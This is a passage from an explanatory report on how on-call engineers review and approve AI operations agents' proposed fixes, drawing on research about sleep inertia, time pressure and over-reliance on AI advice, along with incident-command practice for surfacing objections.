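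In the worked example, the fix is ready after four minutes. An engineer who wakes at once, waits 20 minutes and then reviews the fix for three decides at minute 23, so the approval wait is 19 minutes. If the page passes to the second engineer after ten minutes, the wait is 29 minutes. With the first engineer answering 84% of pages, the mean wait is 0.84 × 19 + 0.16 × 29 = 20.6 minutes, compared with 7.6 when people decide as soon as they can. The 20.6-minute mean exceeds the 17-minute recovery allowance for a 99.99% service.

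Few remedies clear the grogginess after waking faster than waiting does. Coffee takes about 20 minutes to act. Jewett and colleagues' participants were just as impaired whether they got up, showered and ate breakfast in ordinary room light or stayed in bed in dim light. Light-emitting goggles and masks have helped in laboratories, but in a home trial described by Kovac and colleagues, a light source modestly improved alertness and memory while worsening performance on a visual task.

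The most promising recent result comes from Beauchamps, Sauvet and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluate the effectiveness of cognitive stimulation and physiological dynamization on sleep inertia*. They divided 42 healthy people into three groups, one of which did five minutes of breathing exercises, joint rotations and squats on waking. Within the first 20 minutes, this group reacted 49 milliseconds faster than the control group and had 2.3 fewer lapses of attention on a three-minute test. The test measured reaction speed, so it doesn't show that the exercises improve judgement. Both the participants and the researchers also knew who had done the exercises.

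Five minutes of exercises before opening the laptop would raise the mean wait in the example from 7.6 to 12.6 minutes. The review would start at minute 12 instead of minute 7, and at minute 12 Pisani and Bruck's participants were close to normal even after deep sleep. On their 1997 figures, a five-minute pause brings much of the benefit of a 20-minute one, whether or not the person exercises. Their 1999 article reported a slower recovery, which makes that less certain.

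### Delaying only some fixes, or asking someone else

Kovac and colleagues suggest, as a compromise, that emergency crews wait 30 minutes after waking if the call isn't urgent. Firefighters treat a car crash as urgent, for example, but not a fallen tree across a road. This rule suits outages poorly because they are nearly always urgent. A better rule for approvals would depend on whether anyone can undo the fix. It makes little sense to wait 20 minutes before approving a restart that wastes a minute if it's wrong. Waiting makes more sense before deleting files to free disk space or switching to a backup database that lacks the latest orders. If one night-time proposal in ten is irreversible and only those are delayed, the mean in the example rises from 7.6 to 8.9 minutes. The team has to list the irreversible actions in advance, because someone who has just woken shouldn't classify them.

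An approver who is already awake avoids the problem. When a decision can't wait, Hilditch and Vincent recommend checking it with a rested co-worker. Kovac and colleagues suggest staggering sleep within a crew so that one person is always awake for critical tasks. For approvals, the simplest arrangement is to let the awake person decide alone, because requiring the woken engineer's consent as well would bring back the wait. But someone on a night shift will be tired too, especially between 3 and 5 a.m., and a general support desk may not know the system well enough to judge a fix.

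Daytime staff in another time zone avoid sleep inertia and night shifts. At 3:47 a.m. in London, it is normally 7:47 p.m. in San Francisco. A company with offices in both cities can usually find an awake approver at any hour, though some would be working in the evening. The approver needs permission to approve and must know the system well enough to judge when to refuse. If they refuse, the company may still have to wake the local engineer to find the real cause, so in a serious outage it should page that engineer straight away. Kovac and colleagues do not assess splitting teams between time zones. The closest option they consider is replacing on-call duty with staffed shifts around the clock, which removes unpredictable waking but costs more.

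| Who decides, and when | Mean approval wait in the example | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Woken engineer, as soon as possible | 7.6 min | Reviews the fix 7 to 10 minutes after waking |
| Woken engineer, after 20 minutes | 20.6 min | Wait exceeds the 17-minute recovery allowance |
| Woken engineer, after 20 minutes for irreversible fixes only | 8.9 min | Most fixes still get a groggy review |
| Night-shift engineer at the keyboard | 3.0 min | Staffing cost and night-time fatigue |
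| Daytime colleague in another time zone | 4.5 min | Needs a second team that knows the system |

The table assumes that the review always takes three minutes, though people who have just woken may need longer. It also assumes that the night-shift engineer never misses a proposal. The daytime colleague arrives 3.5 minutes after a page, half a minute before the proposal is ready, but misses pages as often as anyone else. The wait is 3 minutes if the colleague answers the page and 12.5 if not, so the average is 0.84 × 3 + 0.16 × 12.5 = 4.5 minutes. Even so, the two arrangements with an awake approver have the shortest waits and probably the best reviews. Companies that can afford neither should consider delaying irreversible fixes, which adds little downtime on average and lets a more alert person review the most dangerous decisions.

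### After a night call

Rest after a night call can improve an engineer's next decision. The incident-management consultancy Great Circle's *Respecting fatigue isn’t coddling* says it is normal at most companies for an engineer to work on an outage from 3 to 5 a.m., attend the morning meeting and still be first in line for pages that night. It recommends giving the engineer a late start or the morning off by default, and putting the backup engineer first in line for the next 12 to 24 hours. It also argues for shorter, more frequent on-call shifts, so less fatigue builds up in each.

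Great Circle praises incident.io's software because, the day after an overnight page, it asks people whether they want cover for their next shift. This is better than nothing, but it relies on tired people to judge their own fatigue, which Great Circle itself warns against. Arranging cover automatically and letting the engineer decline it would be safer.

*Short sleep recovery partially restores decision-making alterations induced by total sleep deprivation* reports that three hours' sleep after a sleepless night improved attention but did not fully restore decision-making. One page at 3:47 a.m. causes much less sleep loss than a sleepless night, but the loss adds up over several pages in a week. Kovac and colleagues note that being on call disturbs sleep even when nobody calls.

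Paging engineers less often at night therefore helps them handle the remaining pages. If an agent restarts a test server at 2 a.m. without asking, the engineer sleeps through a decision that hardly needed a person and is better able to question a risky proposal at 4 a.m.

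## Reviewing under time pressure

Even a wide-awake engineer can approve a wrong fix, because every minute spent reading prolongs the outage. Better shift patterns make approvers less groggy but don't remove this time pressure, which affects daytime reviews too.

### What people skip when they hurry

Olson (2000) sums up earlier research on hurried decisions in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, a report for the US Air Force's staff college. When people have less time, they use less of the available information or use it more superficially. They give more weight to the sources that seem most important, settle on one strategy and perform worse.

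The agent's own summary probably seems like the most important source to an approver. In Microsoft's 3:47 example, the summary relies on a restart that fixed a similar fault in January. An engineer could test that by checking whether memory use started climbing again soon after the January restart, but the proposal doesn't include a graph of memory use, and someone in a hurry probably won't look for one.

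Hurry may also strengthen anchoring. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024) explain that people start from the first information they see and move away from it with effort, and may stop sooner when time is short. They expect people to treat an AI recommendation the same way. An approver who starts from "restart the service" would then find fewer reasons against it when time is short.

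Olson describes a fatal example from aviation. In December 1995, the crew of a Boeing 757 flying to Cali, Colombia, accepted an unexpected offer of a more direct approach, which left them little time to prepare. They meant to steer for a beacon called Rozo but entered only "R", which the flight computer matched to a different beacon nearly 100 miles away in the opposite direction. The computer could not recognise that a turn away from the airport was odd. The crew took almost a minute to notice that they were heading nearly 180 degrees off course, and the aircraft flew into a mountain.

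### Pilots who let the wrong action through

*Management by consent in human-machine systems* (Olson and Sarter, 2001) reports the experiment most like an approval button, in which cockpit automation needed the pilot's consent before acting. This experiment also used Boeing 757 pilots. Thirty pilots each flew eight simulated descents while responding to instructions from air traffic control (clearances). Each descent contained a different hidden conflict that should have led the pilot to refuse or step in.

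*Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems* (Olson and Sarter, 1999) distinguishes two types of conflict. In a goal conflict, the clearance itself is wrong. It might break another restriction on the flight or be impossible to follow, such as an instruction to descend to an altitude above the aircraft. In an implementation conflict, the clearance is fine, but the automation carries it out in a way the pilot doesn't expect, by doing too little, too much or something different.

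The pilots often missed the conflicts, especially under time pressure, and so let through actions they should have stopped. They did worst on implementation conflicts, particularly when the automation did more than they expected. Olson and Sarter blame poor feedback from the automation and the pilots' difficulty in predicting what it would do.

The 757's flight computer shows how this can happen. When a pilot changes the landing runway, the computer deletes the altitude restrictions already entered for the descent, because its designers assumed a new runway would need a new descent path. But if the new runway is parallel to the old one, controllers still expect the aircraft to meet the old restrictions. Olson reports that pilots often miss the deletion. They check that the new runway is there and, once they see it, have no reason to look at the altitudes.

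Software fixes can go wrong in the same way. "Restart prod-api" might mean restarting one copy of the program at a time or all of them at once, which would cut off every customer. Undoing a release might also undo a database change that other programs now depend on. An engineer could check the diagnosis carefully, rightly agree with it and still approve a harmful action. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes experienced developers taking shortcuts with coding agents by treating the agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it will do and assuming that code is correct if it passes its tests. A proposal should therefore give the exact command, list every system it touches and state any side effects. An approver can read that in seconds, and it addresses the type of error that pilots missed most.

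A cluttered layout can also cause reviewers to miss errors. In one simulator study that Olson cites, nearly a quarter of the pilots who opened the page with the information they needed still missed the error, because the page was full of similar-looking numbers. Someone who saw only a record of the pages they opened would have had reason to think they had checked.

Making consent quicker also had a drawback. Pilots whose system loaded clearances into the flight computer automatically knew less about the aircraft's current state and were less likely to notice an instruction to "descend" to an altitude above them. When the aircraft unexpectedly climbed, they were slower to respond or responded wrongly, for example by troubleshooting the autopilot. Entering an altitude by hand takes time but probably makes a pilot think about the number, and one-click approval removes a similar step for engineers.

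Some obvious remedies look doubtful. In *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, Olson (1999) found that pilots detected fewer conflicts when they had high trust in air traffic control, but also when they had low trust in the automation. Telling engineers to distrust the agent may therefore not make them better at catching its mistakes. Detection didn't improve steadily with experience either. Pilots with 600 to 1,500 hours on their aircraft were the least likely to notice the automation's errors, perhaps because they had forgotten some of their training and hadn't yet learned enough on the job to replace it. A second crew member catches relatively few errors, according to research Olson cites, because both people have a similar picture of the situation. Two engineers reading the same proposal would have the same problem.

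The pilots were professionals doing their own job, which makes the experiment more relevant to on-call work than most laboratory studies. But they were using 1990s cockpit displays, and their instructions appeared to come from human controllers, whom pilots have good reason to trust. Engineers may be more or less likely than pilots to miss a bad proposal, so the experiment is better evidence of which errors hurried experts overlook than of how often they overlook them.

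### Whether the recommendation comes first

Swaroop and colleagues tested whether time pressure makes people rely on an AI's recommendation. People recruited online prescribed medicines to sick aliens by applying a set of rules to each alien's symptoms. The AI recommended the best medicine about 60% of the time, an acceptable but second-best one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. The researchers measured over-reliance by how often people gave the AI's answer when it was wrong or second best.

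Some participants saw the AI's recommendation along with the puzzle. Others had to answer first and could change their answer after seeing the recommendation. To create time pressure, the researchers put two countdown clocks on the screen, one for the session and one for the recommended 60 seconds per puzzle. When the 60 seconds ran out, the numbers turned red and went negative, but nothing else happened.

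In the first experiment, 159 participants worked in five-minute blocks with and without the clocks. When the recommendation came first, over-reliance was 51% without the clocks and 56% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. Once people had worked with the clocks, they kept up much the same pace without them, which made the two conditions harder to compare. If engineers do the same, the habits they form in urgent outages could carry over to calmer ones.

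The second experiment avoided this by giving each of its 316 participants either clocks throughout or none.

| When people saw the recommendation | Over-reliance, no clocks | Over-reliance, clocks | Time per puzzle, no clocks | Time per puzzle, clocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the puzzle | 41% | 59% | 76 s | 41 s |
| After giving their own answer | 36% | 44% | 79 s | 55 s |

This time the rise from 41% to 59% was statistically significant. Under time pressure, people who saw the recommendation first also over-relied on it significantly more than those who answered before seeing it.

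Overall accuracy barely reflected the problem. Under time pressure, people who saw the recommendation first scored 74%, and those who answered first scored 76%. Both groups did much better than people with no AI, who scored 51%. Most recommendations were good, so accepting them quickly produced a good average score. For the same reason, a company that judges its approvers by how often approved fixes work could miss a fall in the catch rate.

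The 59% comes from laypeople solving puzzles with no real consequences, so it does not estimate the share of wrong fixes a hurried engineer would approve. Half of the AI's flawed recommendations were acceptable but second-best medicines. The participants also had all the information they needed on the screen, whereas an engineer may have to search for it.

The point at which people have time to think also matters. Swaroop and colleagues describe an experiment by Rastogi and colleagues in which more time reduced anchoring on the AI's recommendation and let people use more of their own knowledge. Cao and colleagues studied only people who answered before seeing the advice. Cutting the time for the initial answer had no consistent effect on reliance, but cutting the time for reconsidering it usually made people rely on the AI less. Most of these results may be explained by hurried people staying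 with the answer they already have, which is the agent's if they read its fix first.

Experts may be better at resisting wrong AI suggestions. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. The experts first worked alone, then repeated the task with AI estimates at least two weeks later. Each time, half the images had a time limit. In about 7% of cases, an expert who had been right alone switched to a wrong answer after seeing the AI's. Under the time limit, these switches were no more frequent, but the resulting errors were larger and the experts relied on the AI more overall. More experienced experts relied on it less.

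Approving a fix is a yes-or-no decision, so how often people switch to a wrong answer is more relevant here than the size of their errors. There is no evidence that hurry made wrong switches more frequent among the pathologists, though with 28 participants and a 7% error rate, there were few cases to compare. Rosbach and colleagues also point out that earlier studies disagree, with some finding less reliance on automation when time is short. There is reasonably good evidence that hurry makes people rely more on a recommendation, but the evidence that it makes experts approve more wrong ones is thinner and comes mainly from pilots.

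### Asking for the engineer's view before showing the fix

An approval screen could show the evidence first, ask the engineer to name the likely cause and only then reveal the agent's fix. In Swaroop and colleagues' second experiment, hurried people who gave their own answer first took 14 seconds longer per puzzle, or about a third more time. The same proportional increase would add one minute to a three-minute review, raising the mean wait in the night-time example from 7.6 to 8.6 minutes. That estimate is too low if the engineer has to investigate from scratch, which seems to take ten minutes or more.

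Sometimes the extra thinking adds no delay. If the team pages the engineer when the alert fires, and its agent is as slow as the Kiro team's, the engineer has more than six minutes to look at the fault before there is anything to approve. If the team waits to page until the proposal is ready, the engineer loses that time and sees the agent's answer before anything else.

Engineers who are asked for their own decision first may reject more good fixes. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a paper on AI support in medical emergencies, notes that this step can reduce acceptance of AI recommendations whether they are right or wrong. *Raising the Stakes* (2025) found that people who took longer over a decision were better at rejecting wrong advice but also rejected more correct advice. They may have slowed down because they already had doubts, so the result doesn't prove that making people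 wait would have the same effect. During an outage, rejecting a correct fix keeps the service down, so asking for the engineer's decision first makes most sense for fixes that could do lasting damage.

A team also can't count on the seriousness of an outage to make people careful. In *Raising the Stakes*, participants with more at stake tended to defer to wrong advice more often, although this trend was not a firm result.

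Some people benefit from answering first much more than others. Swaroop and colleagues found that participants who over-relied on recommendations in the first half of a session usually did so in the second half as well. On hard puzzles under time pressure, these participants were 55% accurate when they saw the recommendation first and 70% accurate when they answered first. The other participants did about as well either way, and were faster on hard puzzles when they saw the recommendation first. Giving engineers different approval screens would be awkward, so it is probably simpler to have everyone answer first, but only on difficult or irreversible fixes.

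### How nuclear analysts put numbers on time

People who assess the safety of nuclear power plants have to estimate how likely operators are to work out what is wrong in time. Swain and Guttmann's *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis* (NUREG/CR-1278, 1983) contains a widely used curve that estimates the chance that a control-room crew has still not diagnosed a single abnormal event after a given time.

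| Minutes since the alarm | Chance that the crew has not diagnosed the event |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 20 | 1% |
| 30 | 0.1% |
| 60 | 0.01% |

Between 10 and 30 minutes, each additional ten minutes cuts the chance of failure by a factor of ten. The handbook gives wide uncertainty ranges for these values, from 1% to 100% at ten minutes.

SPAR-H, a simpler method that Gertman and colleagues published for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 2005, starts with a 1% chance of a failed diagnosis and multiplies it according to the conditions. Barely adequate time, about two thirds of what the task normally needs, multiplies the chance by 10. High stress multiplies it by 2, extreme stress by 5, and degraded fitness, such as fatigue, also by 5. If there isn't enough time to make the diagnosis, the method treats failure as certain.

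Suppose that checking a diagnosis properly takes ten minutes, but an engineer under high stress has less than seven. SPAR-H would give:

0.01 × 10 × 2 = 0.20

With the full ten minutes, the time multiplier falls to 1 and the chance of failure is 0.01 × 2 = 0.02. By this method, about three more minutes would reduce that chance from 20% to 2%.

Now suppose the engineer has also just woken up, and count that as degraded fitness. The three multipliers come to 10 × 2 × 5 = 100, which would make failure certain. When three or more conditions are unfavourable, SPAR-H therefore applies a correction, in which M is the product of the multipliers:

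chance of failure = 0.01 × M ÷ (0.01 × (M − 1) + 1)

With M = 100, this is 1 ÷ 1.99, or about 50%. If the same groggy engineer has the full ten minutes, only two conditions are unfavourable, so the correction doesn't apply and the chance is 0.01 × 2 × 5 = 10%.

Using any of these percentages in a calculation about software approvals would be a mistake. They rest largely on expert judgement about licensed operators, who train in simulators, follow written procedures and use purpose-built alarm panels. They also describe a different kind of failure. A control-room crew fails if it can't find the cause in time, whereas an approver already has a proposed cause and fails by accepting it when it is wrong. A persuasive wrong answer could make failure more likely than having no answer would.

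Even the curve's starting point is unclear in the night-time example, where the engineer decides ten minutes after the alert but has spent only three of them at the keyboard. The curve gives a 10% chance of failure at ten minutes and roughly a third at three minutes. Neither figure fits, because the curve assumes that the crew is already in the control room when the alarm sounds.

SPAR-H's comparison of the time available with the time needed is more useful than its percentages. A team can time rested engineers checking the evidence behind some past proposals, then compare those times with how long live decisions take. If a type of proposal takes the rested engineers eight minutes to check and live reviewers approve it in two, the live reviewers can't be doing the same check.

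### Signs of a hurried approval in the logs

Approval records can show where to look for hollow reviews, but each warning sign also has an innocent explanation.

| Pattern in the log | Innocent explanation | What would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The decision comes sooner than anyone could read the evidence | The approver had followed the investigation since the alert | Messages or searches by the approver before the proposal was ready |
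| The approver never opens the linked logs or graphs | The same graphs were already open in another window | Access records from the monitoring system |
| Nobody has refused a proposal for months | All the proposals were right | Whether any approved fix later proved wrong |
| A restart and a database switch get equally short reviews | The team had already discussed the switch on a call | Notes from the call or the incident channel |
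| One person approves several proposals within seconds | They were steps in one fix, which the approver had read as a whole | Whether the proposals belong to the same plan |
| Reviews get shorter as an outage goes on | The approver understands the fault better by then | Whether the later proposals concern the same fault |

Reading time is the easiest thing to check. At 250 words a minute, a 450-word proposal takes 1 minute 48 seconds to read, not counting time for graphs or logs. If the approver accepts it 20 seconds after opening it, they have read at most about 80 words, unless they already knew the contents. The measurement has to start when the approver opens the proposal, not when the proposal is ready.

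A run of approvals without a refusal can be weak evidence that approvers are missing mistakes. Suppose that 5% of an agent's proposals are wrong and approvers catch every one. They would still have a 0.95^40, or about 13%, chance of refusing none of 40 proposals. Over 100 proposals, the chance falls to 0.6%, so a run without refusals would suggest either that the agent is wrong less than 5% of the time or that approvers are missing its mistakes. Checking which approved fixes failed can help distinguish these explanations.

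More activity in the log doesn't necessarily mean better checking. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people complete programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes introduced a defect. Participants readily noticed a problem when the defect made the automatic checks fail, but when the checks passed, they often missed the defect and remained highly confident. Some ran generic checks that couldn't have revealed it and others misread evidence of it, though both would look diligent in a log.

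The same researchers had earlier interviewed 12 regular AI users, one of whom said, "When I am rushing, I am more mindless". But they found no single behaviour that reliably indicated poor oversight. A short prompt could be careless or just efficient, and a long exchange could consist of automatic requests to try again. Someone who clicks nothing for two minutes may be reading closely or may be away from the screen.

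Asking the approver is often the quickest way to find out whether a fast approval was an informed one. The next day, a colleague can pick a few fast approvals and ask the engineers who gave them which evidence convinced them and what would have made them refuse. An engineer who had followed the investigation should be able to answer easily. If several engineers can't, the likely causes are proposals that are too long, evidence that is too hard to reach, or pages that arrive too late.

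Managers should avoid setting a minimum review time. Engineers could meet it by simply leaving the proposal open before approving it, which would lengthen outages and make the logs look better without any more checking. It may be better to add an automatic test that shows a clear warning when the proposed action would affect more systems than the diagnosis calls for, because people notice visible failures far more readily than silent ones.

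## Running the incident call so that objections are heard

In a large outage, the approver is usually on a call with other engineers, and an incident commander decides what to do next. The other engineers could help check an agent's proposal, since one of them may know a fact that contradicts it. How the commander asks for objections partly determines whether that person speaks up.

### How a commander keeps the call moving

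PagerDuty publishes the rules it teaches its own incident commanders and invites other companies to reuse them. According to PagerDuty's *Incident Commander*, the commander's purpose is to keep the incident moving towards resolution. The commander asks the engineers what is wrong, what they could do about it and how risky each action is. The commander then chooses an action, states the plan and asks, "Are there any strong objections?" If nobody answers, the commander assigns the task to a named person with a time limit, such as three minutes, and checks back when the time is up.

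PagerDuty considers a wrong decision better than no decision. Its *Incident Response Training Course (2018)* advises commanders who can't choose between two options to flip a coin, because a failed attempt at least gives the team new information. Doing nothing is also acceptable if the commander has chosen to wait and see what changes.

Commanders don't need deep technical knowledge. PagerDuty once required it, but reports that dropping the requirement gave it many more commanders and did not affect how well it handled incidents. It also tells commanders not to look at graphs or logs. PagerDuty's *Anti-Patterns* explains that a commander who starts fixing one fault stops watching the rest of the incident.

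These rules came from experience with slow calls. PagerDuty's engineers used to begin by arguing about how severe an incident was, and ten minutes later it had sometimes become worse. When someone asked "Does everyone agree?", people talked over each other and quiet people said nothing, so an important "no" could go unheard among the yeses.

An outage at Google also shows the value of acting before anyone fully understands a fault. For 6 hours and 40 minutes, customers in Europe could not create new clusters, the groups of machines that run their software. The engineers traced the problem to a corrupt software image at 9:56 a.m. and ended the outage at 12:11 p.m. Google's *Incident Response* concludes that restoring all images to an earlier working version would have ended the outage by 10 a.m., even though nobody yet knew exactly where the corrupt image came from.

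Both examples support deciding quickly, but not skipping the check on a diagnosis. Responders rarely change the fix after arguing about severity, but they often do after arguing about the cause.

### What silence means when an agent proposes the fix

PagerDuty's process assumes that the proposed fix comes from an expert on the call, who has looked at the system and can tell the commander how confident they are. When an agent posts a finished proposal, the commander might read it out before anyone has checked it. A commander who lacks technical knowledge and is supposed to stay out of the logs can't check it themselves.

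Silence on an incident call is a poor sign of consent. PagerDuty tells staff that it usually means people are busy working on the problem. Tyack (2019), in *Why Your Engineering Teams Need Incident Commanders*, writes from experience as a PagerDuty commander that experts need quiet periods to investigate. An engineer absorbed in a log may not have heard the question or read the proposal.

PagerDuty chose the word "strong" to remind people that they are in an emergency and that normal concerns might not apply. The wording discourages minor complaints, but the first sign of a wrong diagnosis may be a minor doubt, such as one graph that doesn't fit.

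Research in hospitals shows that people can keep quiet even about serious dangers. *Trade-offs between voice and silence* describes an anaesthesia simulation in which nurses and trainee doctors challenged a senior doctor in only a few of the critical situations he created, some involving fatal drug doses. *The patient is awake and we need to stay calm* describes another simulation, in which junior staff were reluctant to challenge a leader's poor decisions openly, mainly, they said, because the patient was awake and could hear them. Engineers might also hold back when executives are listening. An agent has no seniority, so its proposal should be easier to criticise than a senior doctor's order. But once the commander has announced it as the plan, an engineer who objects is contradicting the commander.

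It may also be nobody's job to check a proposal. PagerDuty bans requests that begin "Can someone...", because everyone assumes that somebody else will respond. "Are there any strong objections?" has the same flaw if the commander relies on it to get a proposal checked. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) reviews two studies in which people checked an automated system in a simulated chemical plant. People working in pairs each checked less than people working alone, and in one study, pairs together did not check significantly more than one person alone.

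A second reviewer can still help. In Cymek's experiments, pairs of people searching images for rare targets found more than individuals did. The second person searched for less time only when they could see what the first had marked. A commander who wants two opinions on a dangerous fix should therefore ask for them separately.

A team that adds more AI agents as reviewers still needs to make one of them responsible for safety. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine on software projects with competing safety and business goals. The teams usually did worse on safety, partly because agents kept to their own tasks and didn't check the whole system. Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to put one agent in charge of safety and give the team a written safety specification.

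### The nearest experiment

No published experiment appears to have tested PagerDuty's rules with an AI agent making the proposals. *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation* (2026) describes a field study of an operations agent with eight on-call engineers, but the engineers reviewed its changes to written procedures rather than approving fixes during a call.

*Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) reports the closest controlled test. People recruited online predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend, with advice from an algorithm. Of the 326 participants, 93 worked alone and the others formed 92 groups, which discussed each case in a chatroom. When the algorithm was wrong, groups followed it 68% of the time and individuals 53%. Groups also followed it more often when it was right, so groups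 and individuals did about equally well overall.

Some groups used the algorithm to settle disagreements; one member wrote "let's just go with the machine". A commander who can't choose between two fixes might use an agent's recommendation the same way, instead of flipping a coin. These groups had no commander and no expertise, and they were right only 58% of the time, so the percentages are weak evidence about engineers. But the experiment shows that discussion alone doesn't make people better at rejecting wrong advice.

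### Stress, executives and tired commanders

According to Google, stress hormones such as cortisol make on-call engineers act on habit instead of thinking deliberately. Google wants engineers to act once they have enough data for a reasonable decision, while still questioning their assumptions. It bases its account on general psychology and includes no measurements of its own engineers.

An incident commander can increase or reduce the stress on a call. Several of PagerDuty's rules reduce it, and they deserve as much attention as its rules about speed.

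One way to bring out objections is to ask about the risks of every proposed action. In PagerDuty's example, asking reveals that restarting all the servers at once, which takes 30 seconds, would disconnect customers, while a gradual restart over 10 minutes would not. When an agent proposes an action, an engineer should answer the same question, because the agent's own description of the risk may depend on the diagnosis that needs checking.

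Commanders can also give people more time when they need it. PagerDuty tells commanders to ask the expert how long a task will take and accept the answer, because unreasonable pressure leads to mistakes. A time limit on a review should therefore set when the commander asks for an update, without forcing the reviewer to approve.

Executives are a common source of pressure. In PagerDuty's example, an executive joins the call and says, "Let's try and resolve this in 10 minutes please!" The commander should ask them to save comments until the end. If an executive tries to overrule a decision, the commander asks, "Do you wish to take command?" Most say no. The commander can remove anyone who keeps interrupting, including the chief executive. This only works if senior managers have agreed to it beforehand. PagerDuty also keeps executives informed in a separate chat channel, with updates every 20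 to 30 minutes. A visible Approve button could make the pressure worse, since an executive can see that a fix is ready and ask why nobody has approved it.

PagerDuty recommends changing commanders about once an hour and sets a limit of three hours, though it rotated commanders and engineers every four hours during an incident in October 2017 that lasted more than ten hours. People who hand over should leave the call, because they can't rest while listening in. The same rule makes sense for whoever is reviewing the agent's proposals.

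### A review procedure for the call

The following procedure adds four steps before the commander accepts an agent's proposal. Each builds on published advice, but nobody has tested the combination.

| Step | What the commander might say | Published practice | What is inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name one reviewer | "Tom, please review this one." | PagerDuty gives every task to a named person | Reviewing a proposal should count as a task |
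| State whether the action can be undone | "If this is wrong, can we go back?" | PagerDuty asks how risky each action is | Reversibility should decide how much checking a fix gets |
| Ask what would show the diagnosis wrong | "What would we see if the cause were something else?" | Google tells engineers to question their assumptions | A specific question will work better than general caution |
| Set the review time by the possible harm | "Take five minutes." | PagerDuty sets time limits and extends them | More harmful mistakes justify longer reviews |

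The reviewer should know the affected system and should not be the commander. One minute of review is enough for a restart that would waste a minute if it failed. If an action could destroy data, the reviewer should have as long as a rested engineer normally needs to check the evidence, which may be ten minutes. If the reviewer hasn't answered when the time runs out, the fix stays unapproved and the commander asks how much longer they need.

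Meanwhile, other engineers can try to limit the damage. Google suggests undoing a recent release or steering traffic away from a faulty region before anyone knows the cause, but warns that these measures can also cause disruption.

The question about evidence is meant to catch explanations that are only partly right. In May 2017, a Google developer noticed that Google Home speakers were fetching a file 48 times a day instead of once, and stopped the release responsible. A colleague linked the problem to a known bug, and the team raised the limit on server traffic and resumed the release. But the bug accounted for only some of the extra traffic. When the release reached every device in June, users lost half of their requests over a weekend. Asking how much of the extra traffic the bug could explain might have exposed the mistake.

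### The procedure in use

Suppose a third of checkouts at an online shop are failing. The agent concludes that the main database is faulty and proposes switching to a backup copy. The backup is four minutes behind, so the switch would lose four minutes of orders. Ruth, the commander, reads out the proposal and asks for strong objections. Tom, the database engineer, has noticed that the warehouse software uses the same database and seems to be working normally. He isn't sure this matters, so he says nothing and the switch goes ahead.

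Following the procedure, Ruth begins, "Tom, please review this one. If it's wrong, can we go back?" Tom tells her they would lose the last four minutes of orders. "Then take five minutes," she says. "What would we see if the database weren't the problem?" Tom answers that other programs would still be getting quick responses from it, and adds, "I think the warehouse is, actually." Ruth asks him to check.

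An executive joins the call and asks why nobody has approved a fix that is ready to go. "Do you wish to take command?" Ruth asks. The executive says no. Two minutes later, Tom reports that the database is healthy, but the latest release of the checkout program is using up all its database connections and not releasing them. Switching to the backup would have lost the orders without fixing the problem, because the program would soon have used up its connections there too. Ruth suggests undoing the release. Tom confirms that they can reinstall it if necessary, and she asks whether anyone has doubts, "even small ones", before telling him to go ahead.

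Tom's check kept a third of checkouts failing for two more minutes, and the delay would have been the same if the agent had been right.

### How far the evidence supports it

Some experimental evidence supports asking people to argue against an AI's recommendation. In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024), 120 groups did a similar prediction task, most of them with a chatbot that raised objections. Groups made more accurate decisions when the chatbot challenged the AI's recommendation and responded to what people said. Challenging the majority's opinion had no clear effect. However, no version of the chatbot significantly reduced how often groups accepted wrong recommendations, and catching those is an approver's main purpose.

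Letting engineers raise doubts anonymously may not make them feel safer. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, studied 24 groups of three "seniors" and one "junior". When an AI presented the juniors' views as its own, the juniors participated more but felt less safe and less satisfied. The atmosphere improved when the AI raised only counterarguments it had generated itself. This favours having the commander ask aloud for contrary evidence every time, so that no engineer has to be the first to introduce doubt.

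Researchers could test this directly by adapting an experiment that Silatani describes in *Incident Groundhog Day*, in which 20 incident managers separately handled the same simulated outage. They could add an agent that makes a plausible but wrong proposal, have half the commanders ask for strong objections and the other half use the four steps, and compare how many wrong fixes each group stopped and how long it took.

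A company can try a smaller version in its own training. De Vesine's *Training new Incident Commanders… with Pokemon!* describes an exercise at the monitoring company Datadog in which a manager suggests a wrong solution partway through, and teams that follow it lose a lot of time. Having the agent make the wrong suggestion instead would show whether anyone on the call checks it. The exercise should also include some correct proposals, because a team that expects every proposal to be wrong will refuse them all.

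## Testing claims of faster recovery

Companies that build or sell AI operations agents often report large cuts in recovery time. An agent can shorten an outage by finding the cause sooner, and it can save more time by acting without approval. A company that still requires human approval gives up only the second saving. To assess a reported gain, a reader therefore first needs to know who decided on the fix in the outages handled with the agent and in those handled without it.

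### Gains with people still deciding

Google has the best-designed comparison. When an engineer declares an incident, an AI system suggests a likely cause and steps for checking it, with links to the relevant logs. Papapanagiotou and colleagues report an A/B test of this feature, which normally means giving it to some cases at random and withholding it from others. The suggestions cut the mean time to mitigation by 10%. Mitigation means stopping the harm to users, which may happen before the full repair. Engineers still chose and carried out the fix, so the whole gain came from better information.

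Google also reports a reduction of roughly 44% for incidents supported by its investigation dashboards. A dashboard gathers the evidence about an incident on one screen and draws on more than a hundred automatic checks written by product teams. People decided on the fix here too. Papapanagiotou and colleagues don't explain which incidents they compared with the supported ones. Teams probably write checks for the faults they know best, which they would fix faster than average anyway. The 10% figure is more trustworthy.

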